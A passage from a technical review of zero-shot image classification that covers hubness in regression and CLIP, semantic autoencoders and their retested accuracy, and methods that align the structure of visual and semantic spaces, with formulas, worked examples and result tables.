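Σ_seen ℓ(x_i, a_{y_i}) + γ Σ_unlabelled min_c ℓ(x_i, a_c) + λ‖W‖²

where ℓ is the error of matching an image to a class vector. For each unlabelled image, the middle term counts only the unseen class that currently fits best, and training then improves that fit. If the best fit is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping all class vectors into clusters, predicting the five likeliest clusters for an image and considering only the unseen classes in them.

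Niu and colleagues' label refinement limits the same risk by accepting the most confident labels first, 100 images at a time on CUB and Dogs. On Dogs, accuracy rose steadily from 44.6% to 50.6% over about 50 rounds. The gradual version beat the one-step version on all three datasets, by 4.4 points on CUB.

The main objection to transductive methods remains that they need unlabelled images of the unseen classes in advance. *Transferrable Feature and Projection Learning with Class Hierarchy for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) and the 2017 survey both point out that new classes typically appear over time, after training. A system that must identify the first photograph of a new species has no cluster to learn from. The transductive figures are the relevant ones for a museum that already has a large archive of unlabelled photographs. The conventional transductive setting also requires someone to have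 established that every image shows an unseen class.

### Why regression creates hubs

Domain shift depends on what the classes look like, but hubs can arise from the geometry of regression and nearest-neighbour search alone. Shigeto and colleagues explain this with two propositions, one about the length of the predicted vectors and one about which class vectors are closest to them. They centre all data, so the origin is the average of the training data.

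The first proposition applies to ridge regression with any penalty λ ≥ 0, including zero. With X as the matrix of image features and A as the matrix of correct class vectors,

‖XW‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖₂

Here ‖·‖₂ is a matrix's largest singular value, which for centred data measures the spread along the direction of greatest variation. The predictions XW therefore can't spread further than the correct vectors. The proof uses XW = [X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ]A. The bracketed matrix has norm σ²/(σ² + λ) ≤ 1, where σ is the largest singular value of X.

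The proposition assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, but it covers only the training images. Shigeto and colleagues expect test images to behave the same way. In the simplest case, with one feature and one attribute, the predictions shrink even without a penalty. Their variance is r² times that of the attribute, where r is the correlation between the feature and the attribute. If r is 0.7, about half the variance is lost. The predictions shrink because the regression predicts an average attribute value for each feature value, and averages vary less than individual values.

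Shrinkage matters because of how distance works. For a prediction z and a class vector a,

‖z − a‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖a‖² − 2z·a

‖z‖² depends only on the image and ‖a‖² only on the class, so only z·a measures how well the two match. Shrinking z shrinks z·a but not ‖a‖², so images are matched more often to classes with short vectors. If z = 0, every image is matched to the class with the shortest vector.

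The proposition about distances makes this precise. It assumes that the d components of the class vectors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance s². The predictions may have any distribution with mean zero. Take two fixed class vectors whose squared lengths differ by γ standard deviations. The average squared distance from a prediction to the longer vector then exceeds the average to the shorter one by

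Δ = √2 γ √d s²

The result follows from the distance formula, because z·a averages to zero when z does. It holds for any pair of classes, so the vectors nearest the origin tend to become hubs.

Suppose the predictions, like the class vectors, are normally distributed, with variance t² in each component and no relation to either class. In high dimensions, the shorter of two class vectors is then closer to the prediction with probability about Φ(γs/2t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without any bias, this probability would be 50%. If the squared lengths are one standard deviation apart (γ = 1), it is 69% when predictions and class vectors have the same spread, and 89% when the predictions have shrunk to 0.4 of the class vectors' spread.

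### Reversing the direction

Shigeto and colleagues propose running the regression from class vectors to visual features. The nearest-neighbour search then takes place in the visual space, where the regression has shrunk the class vectors but not the images. If the class vectors have 0.4 times the spread of the images, the shorter vector in the same calculation is the nearer one only 58% of the time.

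In the three-class example, suppose the images have features of −2, 0 and 2, and regression in either direction multiplies the values it maps by 0.4. Mapping the images gives model A's predictions and makes the middle class a hub. Mapping the class vectors instead puts them at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and every image is closest to the vector of its own class.

The general argument for reversal assumes that both spaces have the same number of dimensions, that images and class vectors are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and that the two are independent. Shigeto and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not meet such strong assumptions. Independence is particularly strange because it means that an image is unrelated to its own class. The argument can therefore be used to compare the tendency to form hubs with and without reversal, but not to predict accuracy.

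A third proposition in the paper assumes only that class vectors become rarer with distance from the origin, and does not require normality. For a given distance between an image and its own class vector, that vector is more likely to be the closest one if the image is further from the origin, because fewer other class vectors are nearby. Mapping images into the semantic space pulls them toward the origin, where a wrong class vector is more likely to be the closest.

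### Experiments on projection direction

Shigeto and colleagues tested both directions on AWA1, using 500 visual features and word vectors as class vectors. They measured hubness as the skewness of the number of images matched to each class vector. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and a few unusually large counts make it high.

| Method | Per-class accuracy (%) | Skewness |
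|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, images to word vectors | 22.6 | 2.61 |
| The same, with distances adjusted to reduce hubs | 34.5 | 2.17 |
| CCA, images and word vectors to a common space | 9.2 | 2.00 |
| Ridge regression, word vectors to images | 41.3 | 0.08 |

Reversing the regression nearly doubled accuracy and almost eliminated the skewness. The reversed regression reached 40.0%, compared with the 39.7% that Akata and colleagues had reported for a learned compatibility score in a similar set-up. Changing the direction was therefore enough to make simple ridge regression competitive.

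Skewness measures how asymmetric the counts are, but not how large a hub is. With the ten unseen classes of AWA1, it reaches its maximum of 2.67 whenever one class receives more images than the others and the other nine receive equal numbers. The value of 2.61 therefore indicates that one class stands out, but that class could have received 30% of the images or 90%. The counts can also be uneven when every image is classified correctly, if the classes differ in size.

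The effect was larger in tasks with more candidates. When Shigeto and colleagues matched French words to their English translations, reversing the mapping raised accuracy from 0.3% to 36.6% and lowered skewness from 67.8 to 2.6. On artificial data with 2,000 test pairs, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 87.6%.

Zhang, Xiang and Gong (2016), in *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning*, made the same change in a neural network. Two layers turn a class vector into 1,024 visual features, and training minimises the squared distance to the features of the class's images. To test the direction, they moved the two layers to the image side, so that the network predicted attributes instead. Accuracy on AWA1 fell from 86.7% to 60.6%. Plain linear regression was also more accurate when it predicted visual features (74.8% on AWA1 and 45.7% on CUB) than when it predicted attributes (54.0% and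 40.7%). The AWA1 scores in both directions are probably too high, like others that predate the current split.

Hubs are unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy on AWA1. Zhang and colleagues report a skewness of 0.42 for the network that predicts attributes and −0.48 for the one that predicts visual features. Neither value indicates a strong hub, yet accuracy differs by 26 points. The direction of prediction also determines whether distances are computed over 85 predicted attributes or 1,024 visual features, and the visual features may separate the animals better.

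On CUB, the reported skewness fell from 8.27 to 2.26. The 8.27 cannot be right for 50 unseen classes, because the formula gives at most 6.86 for 50 candidates. It may come from a longer list of candidates or a different calculation.

### A test that separates the two errors

Accuracy and skewness often change together, but this does not show how many mistakes hubs cause. Reversing the regression does not isolate the effect of hubs either, because it also changes the effect of domain shift. A test that changes one thing at a time is more specific. It needs labelled images of the unseen classes, so it can diagnose a model but cannot be part of a zero-shot method.

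1. Count how many images each class vector attracts, and from which classes. A hub attracts images of many classes, while a displaced class usually loses its images to one or two neighbours.
2. Add a constant to the score of each class, chosen so that every class gets as many predictions as it has images. The gain in accuracy estimates the errors due to hubs.
3. Replace each class vector with the average prediction for half of that class's images, and test on the other half. Any further gain estimates the displacement that the constants could not correct.

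If the score is minus the squared distance, adding 2 to the scores of both outer classes raises model A's accuracy from 33% to 100%. Model B already predicts each class the right number of times, so the constants change nothing, but replacing the class vectors raises its accuracy to 100%. Errors that remain after all three steps come from variation between images of the same class, or from features that do not separate the classes.

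Domain shift and hubness are harder to separate in a real model. If most pig images land near the hippopotamus's vector, the hippopotamus gets too many predictions, and the constants may correct some errors caused by domain shift. The counts from the first step help tell the two apart, because a class whose surplus predictions are almost all pigs is not a hub. Shrinkage also contributes to the displacement that the last step corrects, so the gain from that step is an upper estimate of the effect of domain shift.

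### Hubs in image-text models

Hubs also occur in CLIP. The model turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors in the same space, then chooses the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Image vectors and text vectors form separate clusters, and the distance between them is called the modality gap.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that closing this gap can create hubs. They studied a correction that moves the clusters together. If g is the average image vector minus the average text vector, the correction changes each image vector x to x − αg and each text vector t_c to t_c + αg. Their dot product becomes

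x·t_c + α x·g − α g·t_c − α²‖g‖²

Only the third term adds an amount that differs between classes. This amount, −α g·t_c, does not depend on the image, so the correction gives class c the same bonus for every image.

On ten image datasets, a strong correction (α = 0.5) lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 points. Classes with a larger bonus tended to receive more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. At the setting with the lowest accuracy, the correction turned 33,804 right answers into wrong ones, and on average five classes per dataset received 67% of these. A larger CLIP model also lost accuracy, by 10.5 points.

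Sato and colleagues then subtracted the bonus from the scores, much like the second step of the test above. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and in most cases some of the lost accuracy returned, which is good evidence that the bonus helps cause the hubs. Another remedy, which also subtracts each class's average similarity to its ten closest images, roughly halved the loss, to 7.4 points. This remedy is transductive because it needs a collection of test images.

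These hubs come mostly from the correction, but the original model also distributes its predictions unevenly. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 are equally common in the test set, yet the Gini coefficient of the original model's predictions was about 0.27, where 0 means that every class is predicted equally often. The strong correction roughly doubled the coefficient.

*TowerBridge* (2026) measured hubs in 21 CLIP models on a different task, in which the model must find the photograph that belongs to a caption. Here a hub is a photograph that appears among the top ten results for unusually many captions. In the median model, 28.1% of wrong answers were hubs, and in one widely used version of CLIP the share was 41.2%. A correction that adjusts the models' outputs lowered the median to 18.7%. Without the hub, some of the wrongly matched captions would have been matched to another wrong photograph,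 so these shares are upper limits on the errors that hubs cause.

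## Semantic autoencoders and the reconstruction constraint

Regression from images to class vectors tends to create hubs, and regression in the opposite direction creates fewer. Kodirov, Xiang and Gong (2017) combined the two directions in *Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning*. Their semantic autoencoder (SAE) uses the same weight matrix to turn an image's features into a class vector and back again. They argued that a mapping that must allow the features to be reconstructed keeps more visual information and therefore suffers less from projection domain shift.

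### The objective and its solution

An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and then tries to restore the input from the code. In this section, each column of the matrix X holds the d visual features of one training image (earlier formulas had them in rows). A linear autoencoder has an encoder W with K rows and d columns and a decoder W* with d rows and K columns. Training minimises

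‖X − W*WX‖²

Training needs no labels. If K is smaller than d, the model usually loses some information. With centred data, it loses the least by keeping the K directions along which the features vary most. The individual numbers in the code need not have an interpretable meaning.

SAE gives them a meaning by requiring each image's code to equal the class vector of its class. If the columns of S are these class vectors, the requirement is WX = S. The weights are also tied, which means that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, W* = Wᵀ. The task is then to

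minimise ‖X − WᵀWX‖² subject to WX = S

No matrix can normally meet this constraint exactly. On AWA2, each row of W has 2,048 weights, and they would have to satisfy 23,527 equations, one per training image. Kodirov and colleagues therefore replace WX with S in the first term and turn the constraint into a penalty:

‖X − WᵀS‖² + λ‖WX − S‖²

The first term is the decoder's error and the second is the encoder's. The replacement makes the loss quadratic in W, so it has a closed-form solution. Had they kept WᵀWX, the loss would be of fourth degree. Setting the derivative to zero gives

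−S(Xᵀ − SᵀW) + λ(WX − S)Xᵀ = 0

and collecting the terms with W on one side gives

SSᵀW + λWXXᵀ = (1 + λ)SXᵀ

With A = SSᵀ, B = λXXᵀ and C = (1 + λ)SXᵀ, this is the Sylvester equation AW + WB = C. W has a matrix on its left in one term and on its right in the other, so a single matrix inverse can't isolate it, but the Bartels–Stewart algorithm solves the equation quickly. The solution is unique unless A and B both have a zero eigenvalue. Once A, B and C are computed, the solving time depends on the number of features, not the number of images. Training on AWA1 took 1.3 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ESZSL.

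A trained SAE can classify an image by encoding it and choosing the closest class vector, or by decoding the class vectors and choosing the one closest to the image. Both methods use the same dot product, because (Wx)·a = x·(Wᵀa). With cosine similarity, they differ only in the length that divides each class's score. Kodirov and colleagues found that the two methods differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy on the attribute datasets.

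### One feature and one attribute

With a single feature x and a single attribute s, the matrix W is one number w, and the Sylvester equation gives

w = (1 + λ)Σsx / (Σs² + λΣx²)

where the sums run over the training images. When λ is 0, w is Σsx / Σs², the least-squares weight for predicting the feature from the attribute. As λ grows, w approaches Σsx / Σx², the weight for predicting the attribute from the feature. Changing λ therefore moves SAE between regression in one direction and regression in the other.

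Suppose one seen class has attribute value −1 and two images with features −3 and −1, and another has attribute value 1 and two images with features 1 and 3. Then Σsx is 8, Σs² is 4 and Σx² is 20.

| λ | w | Average code of each class (correct: ±1) | Decoded feature (class average: ±2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | ±4 | ±2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | ±2.4 | ±1.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | ±1.33 | ±0.67 |
| very large | 0.4 | ±0.8 | ±0.4 |

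One weight cannot be right for both jobs here. The decoder needs 2, while a weight of 0.5 would give the correct average codes.

The balance between the two regressions depends on λΣx² relative to Σs², so λ = 1 does not necessarily give them equal influence. Multiplying every feature by 10 makes Σx² a hundred times larger, so λ would have to be a hundred times smaller to keep the same balance.

The same formula holds with many features and attributes if the axes follow the eigenvectors of SSᵀ and XXᵀ. Let α_i be the sum of squares of the class vectors along semantic axis i, β_j the sum of squares of the features along visual axis j, and c_ij the sum of their products. The weight that connects the two axes is

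w_ij = (1 + λ)c_ij / (α_i + λβ_j) = [(1 + λ)/λ] × c_ij / (β_j + α_i/λ)

Ridge regression from images to class vectors gives c_ij / (β_j + penalty), with the same penalty for every i and j. SAE's encoder is therefore ridge regression in which each semantic axis has its own penalty, α_i/λ, followed by multiplication by a constant that does not affect cosine similarity. Kodirov and colleagues argue that the reconstruction term makes a separate penalty on the weights unnecessary. The formula shows that this is because the reconstruction term is already a penalty on the encoder's weights.

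This penalty can be very small. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning*, which uses SAE as its base model, sets λ to 500,000 on every dataset. If the class vectors have length 1, the values of α_i on AWA2 add up to the number of training images, 23,527, so no penalty α_i/λ can exceed 0.05. At this λ, SAE is close to ordinary least squares from images to attributes.

### What reconstruction preserves

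Kodirov and colleagues claim that the projection must preserve all the information in the original visual features. That would be a strong reason to expect better transfer, since details that do not matter for the seen classes may matter for unseen ones. But the decoder in the final objective receives the class vector, which is the same for every image of a class. If μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and n_c is its number of images, the reconstruction error splits into two parts:

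‖X − WᵀS‖² = Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − Wᵀa_c‖² + Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_{y_i}‖²

The last sum measures how much images differ from their class average and does not depend on W. In the small example, it is 4 for every value of w. So the decoder can at best recover a class average, and training does not reward preserving the difference between a black collie and an orange one. The original constraint, WX = S, had the same limit because it would also have given every collie the same code.

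Reconstruction doesn't add directions that the seen classes lack either. Let q be a vector perpendicular to every seen class vector, so that qᵀS = 0. Multiplying the Sylvester equation by qᵀ from the left leaves

λqᵀWXXᵀ = 0

If XXᵀ is invertible and λ is positive, then qᵀW = 0 for every vector q orthogonal to the seen class vectors. Every encoded image Wx therefore lies in the span of the seen class vectors, as with ridge regression. The decoder Wᵀ also maps every such q to zero.

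In *Zero-Shot Visual Recognition using Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Embedding Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) object more broadly that classification needs images of one class to have nearly the same code, while reconstruction needs different images to have different codes. They tested for this conflict with neural networks that rebuild the photograph itself. In one version, they trained an encoder for classification, froze it and trained a decoder on its codes. In another, they trained the encoder and decoder together, as in SAE. On images of unseen classes, the mean squared pixel error was 0.07 to 0.09 with the frozen encoder and 0.26 to 0.29 with joint training.

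The conflict between the two goals can't fully explain this result. If the frozen encoder has the lowest possible classification loss, a joint model that minimised the weighted sum of both losses would reconstruct the training images at least as well as the model with the frozen encoder. The joint model must therefore have trained poorly or generalised poorly to the unseen classes. The linear SAE has a convex loss, so its training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Its class-average limit is therefore clearer evidence against the claim about visual information.

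### The original ablation

Kodirov and colleagues compared SAE with ridge regression in each direction alone to measure the benefit of combining them. The table gives conventional accuracy in per cent on the older splits. The SUN split has only 10 unseen classes.

| Method | AWA1 | CUB | aPY | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images to attributes | 60.6 | 41.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| Attributes to images | 80.4 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 84.5 |
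| SAE, using the encoder | 84.7 | 61.4 | 55.4 | 91.0 |

SAE's encoder beat regression in the same direction by 24 points on AWA1 and 20 on CUB. Reversing the regression accounted for about 20 of these points on AWA1 and about 11 on CUB. SAE added a further 4.3 points on AWA1 and 9.0 on CUB.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the reconstruction term. The paper reports the same figures for reversed regression as it lists for the method of Shigeto and colleagues in its comparison with earlier work. If those figures came from a run with different image features, the features could explain part of SAE's lead. SAE's encoder is equivalent to ridge regression with a different penalty for each axis, so the natural control would be ridge regression on the same features with a carefully tuned penalty. That would show whether the form of SAE's penalty helps or only its strength.

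### The retest

Xian and colleagues first ran SAE with its published code and image features and reproduced the 84.7% accuracy on AWA1. They then switched to the ResNet features and per-class accuracy used in the rest of their benchmark. The first three columns of figures below are conventional accuracies, and U and S come from the generalised test on the clean split. All are percentages.

| Dataset | Original paper | Old split | Clean split | U | S |
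|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 1.8 | 77.1 |
| CUB | 61.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 7.8 | 54.0 |
| SUN (72 unseen classes) | 65.2 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| aPY | 55.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 80.9 |

Xian and colleagues give two reasons for the first drop on AWA1. The original figure was accuracy averaged over all images, while the accuracy averaged over classes was 82.0%. The original features were also better than those of a standard GoogLeNet, because Kodirov and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and averaged the features of five random crops of each image.

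The larger drop, from 80.6% to 53.0%, comes from the change of split, because the pretrained network had already learned six of the ten unseen classes in the old split. Every method lost accuracy on AWA1 on the clean split, but SAE lost the most and fell from first place to ninth out of 13.

The split does not explain the result on CUB, where accuracy was about 33% on both versions. Per-class averaging should also matter little, because the bird classes are similar in size. Better features might explain some of the original paper's 28-point advantage, although Xian and colleagues chose ResNet because it worked better than GoogLeNet. Different settings of λ are another possible cause, but the 2025 attribute-selection study reached 38.8% on CUB with its fixed λ, still far below the original 61.4%.

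The aPY result suggests an extreme hub. With 12 unseen classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a per-class accuracy of 1/12, or 8.3%. The 2025 study measured 5.50% over all images, and in one series of tests it got the same figure with 4, 25, 52, 59 and 64 attributes. That would be unlikely unless the classifier kept choosing one class. A complete numerical failure is less likely, because SAE recognised 80.9% of the seen-class images in the generalised test of Xian and colleagues.

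SAE's accuracy on AWA1's unseen classes fell from 53.0% to 1.8% when the seen classes were added as possible answers. Kodirov and colleagues had reported good results in a generalised test, but measured the area under the curve of seen against unseen accuracy. SAE's area was 0.579 on AWA1 and 0.448 on CUB, compared with 0.583 and 0.356 for a version of SYNC. A uniform bias toward the seen classes does not lower this area, so SAE could score well on it and still have near-zero accuracy on unseen classes when the seen classes are also possible answers.

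Even so, the retested models cannot reach the areas originally published. Subtracting a constant from the seen classes' scores cannot raise U above the conventional accuracy, and S cannot exceed 100%, so the area is at most the conventional accuracy. For the retested models this limit is 0.53 on AWA1 and 0.33 on CUB, below the published areas. Tuning the constant could recover much of the accuracy SAE lost when it assigned images of unseen classes to seen ones, but it could not reverse the drop in conventional accuracy.

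### Giving the decoder more information

Giving the decoder information that differs between images can avoid the class-average limit. *Discriminative Embedding Autoencoder with a Regressor Feedback for Zero-Shot Learning* (2019) gives the decoder an embedding of the individual image along with the class vector, so the decoder can reconstruct an orange collie differently from a black one.

However, a decoder with a second source of information may stop using the semantic code. Chen and colleagues tested a network whose encoder had two branches, only one of which they used for classification. The pixel error fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, but the decoder gave the classification branch almost no weight, so the low error was not evidence that the semantic code had preserved anything.

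Their own method, SP-AEN, trains a separate encoder for reconstruction. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the two encoders' codes, while the classification encoder learns to make this difficult. The aim is to pass on visual details without using one code for both classification and reconstruction. Compared with training for classification alone, this raised H from 32.9% to 46.6% on CUB and from 28.5% to 37.1% on AWA2. Conventional accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.4% on CUB but fell from 60.2% to 58.5% on AWA2 and from 35.8% to 24.1% on aPY. The gain in H on AWA2 and aPY therefore did not come from distinguishing unseen classes more accurately.

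### Adding the class vector to the input

In *An Integral Projection-Based Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2023) instead change the encoder's input by appending the class vector to each image's visual features, and solve the same Sylvester equation. They report conventional accuracies of 92.9% on AWA1, 82.0% on AWA2, 80.1% on CUB and 94.4% on SUN. The SUN figure is 28 points above the next best method in their comparison.

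There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. During training, the encoder can now reach zero error by copying the appended class vector and ignoring the image. The paper also does not make clear what replaces that vector at test time, when the image's class is unknown, and using the correct class's vector would put the answer in the input.

The larger input also makes the equation less stable. When the seen class vectors do not span the semantic space, SSᵀ has a zero eigenvalue. Appending these vectors to the features gives the second matrix a zero eigenvalue too, so the solution is no longer unique. Heyden and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their accuracy oscillates as λ changes.

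Their measures are also inconsistent. In the conventional test on AWA1, they report a recall of 73.6% and a per-class accuracy of 92.9%, although recall averaged over classes is the same quantity as per-class accuracy. In the generalised test, U was only 12.0% on AWA1 and 29.2% on AWA2, so the method was still strongly biased towards seen classes on the animal datasets. U was much higher on CUB (67.3%) and SUN (84.5%).

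### Other codes and fewer attributes

Some variants keep the closed-form solution but change what the autoencoder encodes. *Class label autoencoder for zero-shot learning* (2018) also leads to a Sylvester equation. *Zero-shot Multi-level Feature Transmission Policy Powered by Semantic Knowledge Base* (2023) uses two linear autoencoders, one for visual features and one for class vectors, that share an intermediate code, so an image's code does not have to be a list of attributes.

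The 2025 attribute-selection study keeps SAE unchanged and removes attributes from the class vectors. In each of five rounds, it treats a fifth of the seen classes as unseen and selects the attributes that best help recognise them. The main version keeps attributes selected in at least three rounds. On AWA2, this kept 82 of the 85 attributes and raised accuracy over all unseen-class images from 40.4% to 44.0%. Some of the gain may be chance, since the same procedure reached 41.3% when it started from a random ranking of the attributes. On aPY, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 21.3%, so removing 21 attributes was enough to stop SAE from assigning every image to the same class.

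A second version of the study searched combinations of attributes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. The search raised accuracy on CUB from 38.8% to 41.5% with about half the attributes. Each search trained SAE about 7,000 times, which would be impractical with a method that is slow to train.

More recent autoencoders for zero-shot tasks are mostly variational, meaning they encode an input as a probability distribution. They include *GenZSL*, which generates features for unseen classes from those of similar seen classes, and *SCALE* (2026), which recognises human actions from the movement of skeletons.

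### A closed-form method without reconstruction

The group behind the 2023 variant has since dropped the reconstruction term. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, start from a classifier already trained on the seen classes and predict the weights it would need for an unseen class. Let the columns of Z be CLIP's text vectors for the seen classes, and let the columns of V be the classifier's weights for them. Ridge regression from text to weights gives

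P = VZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

and multiplying P by the text vector of a new class gives the weights for that class. Fitting P takes one pair of vectors per seen class, so only 40 pairs on AWA2.

In a fully trained network, the weights for a class tend to point in the same direction as the average features of its images, a pattern known as neural collapse. CAST therefore predicts roughly a class average, which is also the most that SAE's decoder can recover. In the conventional test on AWA2, one version of CAST reached about 70% accuracy, similar to a classifier built from two labelled images per unseen class. Replacing CLIP's text vectors with the dataset's own attributes lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

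In the generalised test, CAST reached U = 46.2% and H = 60.9% on AWA2. The best earlier method in the comparison that also learned the link from text to weights without images had an H of 51.6%. On CUB, that earlier method was ahead, with 56.5% to CAST's 46.9%. Besides removing reconstruction, CAST uses CLIP and reduces seen-class bias by computing probabilities for the seen and unseen classes separately, then choosing the more confident prediction. Its much higher U than SAE's on AWA2 therefore does not show that removing reconstruction helps.

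Like SAE, CAST ignores any part of a text vector outside the span of the seen classes' vectors, because P maps that part to zero. Heyden and colleagues use the length of this outside part to estimate in advance how hard a class will be. Among AWA2's unseen classes, the blue whale had the longest outside part, and its predicted weights were also the furthest from those of a classifier trained on real blue whale images. For the dolphin, bobcat, giraffe and seal, the outside part was close to zero and the predicted weights were nearly right. Average accuracy was also lower on datasets with a longer average outside part, though the comparison covered only four datasets.

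## Aligning the structure of visual and semantic spaces

Ridge regression and SAE fit each training image to the vector of its own class. Their losses contain no term for how the classes relate, for example that a horse looks more like a donkey than like a dolphin. Other methods use these relations by assuming that classes with similar descriptions also look similar, so that the arrangement of the class vectors indicates where images of an unseen class should lie.

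Researchers often describe this arrangement as a manifold, a shape that looks flat close up but may curve on a larger scale. Over a few metres of the Earth's surface, for example, a path along the ground is as long as a straight line, but a tunnel from London to Sydney would be much shorter than any route over the surface. *Learning Robust Visual-semantic Mapping for Zero-shot Learning* (2021) explains that manifold learning assumes data with many dimensions lie on a shape with fewer. A few dozen class vectors are too few points to trace a surface, so zero-shot papers use the term loosely, usually to mean the distances between classes or a graph that links each class to its nearest neighbours.

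### Points and structure

Point alignment brings each image close to the vector of its class by minimising

Σ_i ‖x_iᵀW − a_{y_i}‖²

Structure alignment compares the distances between classes. If m_c is the average feature vector of class c, one measure of the mismatch is

Σ_{c,c′} (‖m_c − m_c′‖ − ‖a_c − a_c′‖)²

Rotating or shifting either space leaves this second sum unchanged, so the two spaces need not have the same axes or number of dimensions. Distances alone do not determine where each class lies, but labelled images of the seen classes supply that information, so the two kinds of alignment complement each other.

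Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Recognition using Dual Visual-Semantic Mapping Paths*, show why a map fitted to individual points also depends on whether the visual and semantic spaces have similar structure. Suppose the seen classes are horse (1, 0) and tiger (0, 1), with the attributes "hooves" and "stripes", and the unseen class is zebra (1, 1). In the semantic space, zebra is the sum of horse and tiger. If the average zebra photograph is also the sum of the average horse and tiger photographs, a linear map that is correct for both seen classes sends it to (1, 1). If it is instead 0.9 times the average horse plus 0.3 times the average tiger, the same map sends it to (0.9, 0.3), which is closer to horse (squared distance 0.10) than to zebra (0.50).

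In general, let the average image of an unseen class be m_u = Σ_c α_c m_c, and let p = Σ_c β_c a_c be the part of its class vector inside the span of the seen ones. If both sets of weights give the same point in the visual space, a linear map f with f(m_c) = a_c for every seen class gives

f(m_u) = f(Σ_c β_c m_c) = Σ_c β_c a_c = p

The proof requires m_u to be an exact combination of the seen averages. With 2,048 features and 40 seen classes, an unseen animal's average will usually have a part outside their span, which can change the prediction. The result also applies only to the class average, not to the individual images scattered around it.

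### Measuring the agreement

Li and colleagues turned this condition into a measurement. They computed the visual position of each unseen bird species in CUB from its photographs, v_α = Σ_c α_c m_c, and the position that its description implies, v_β = Σ_c β_c m_c. Their agreement score is the average over unseen classes of

exp(−‖v_α − v_β‖ / (‖v_α‖ ‖v_β‖))

which is 1 when the positions coincide. The table compares the score with conventional accuracy, using image features from GoogLeNet alone or from three networks together.

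| Class vector | Accuracy, one network (%) | Agreement | Accuracy, three networks (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.7 | 0.38 | 25.7 | 0.55 |
| Word2Vec | 26.3 | 0.40 | 27.5 | 0.56 |
| Attributes | 51.1 | 0.47 | 54.6 | 0.63 |
| Attributes and Word2Vec | 51.6 | 0.52 | 56.3 | 0.67 |

With either set of features, the class vectors rank in the same order by agreement and by accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the semantic space affects accuracy. But the increase in accuracy is far from proportional to the increase in agreement. With one network, accuracy nearly doubles as the agreement score rises from 0.40 to 0.47, then gains only half a point as the score rises to 0.52.

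Scores computed with different image features are not comparable. GloVe with three networks scores higher than attributes with one network (0.55 against 0.47) but has only half the accuracy. The formula probably explains this. Multiplying all features by k multiplies the numerator by k and the denominator by k², so longer feature vectors raise the score even if the structures agree no better. Joining three networks' features of similar length makes the vectors about √3 times longer. That alone would raise the attribute score from 0.47 to about 0.65, close to the 0.63 that Li and colleagues measured.

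They also used the idea to improve a classifier. Their method finds the 100 images whose predicted vectors are closest to a class vector and replaces that vector with the average features of those images. It then fits a new map and repeats the process. Two rounds raised conventional accuracy from 51.6% to 61.8% on CUB and from 78.7% to 85.7% on the old split of AWA1. The method is transductive, like label propagation, so some of the gain comes from the unlabelled test images.

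### Where the assumption fails

Classes with similar descriptions can look different. Word vectors produce many such pairs. For example, grass, trees and snakes have similar word vectors because they appear together in writing about forests, but a snake does not look like a tree. Attributes cause the same problem when they leave out the visible difference between two classes, as in a pair Pu and colleagues found whose attributes were nearly identical. A method that preserves semantic distances then gives the two classes nearly the same position or classifier, although their photographs would be easy to tell apart.

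Classes can also look alike but be far apart in the semantic space. A hawk moth hovering at a flower looks much like a hummingbird, but WordNet places the moth among insects and the hummingbird among birds. If moths are unseen, their description puts them near butterflies, while their photographs lie near those of hummingbirds. A map that is correct for every seen class will then wrongly place the moth photographs near hummingbirds in the semantic space.

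Li and colleagues report an error of this kind on AWA1. In the generalised test, their method always classified chimpanzees, an unseen class, as gorillas, a seen one. They suggest the two classes are very close in the visual space. The attributes of the two apes are probably similar too, so this is not a clear example of the reverse case. The same method raised accuracy on leopards from 9% to 89% in one round, so its effect differs greatly between classes.

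### Distances along a graph of classes

*Zero-Shot Object Recognition by Semantic Manifold Distance* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2015) replaced the straight-line distance between an image and a class vector with a random walk over a graph of classes. Each class, seen or unseen, links to its nearest seen classes, and a test image links to the seen classes it most resembles. The walk starts at the image, moves between seen classes and stops when it reaches an unseen class. The predicted class is the unseen class where the walk is most likely to stop.

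Let T contain the probabilities of the first step from the image to each seen class, Q those of steps between seen classes, and R those of steps from seen to unseen classes. A walk that takes n steps between seen classes before it stops has the stopping probabilities TQⁿR. Summing over all n gives

T(I + Q + Q² + …)R = T(I − Q)⁻¹R

Only T depends on the image, so the rest needs computing once.

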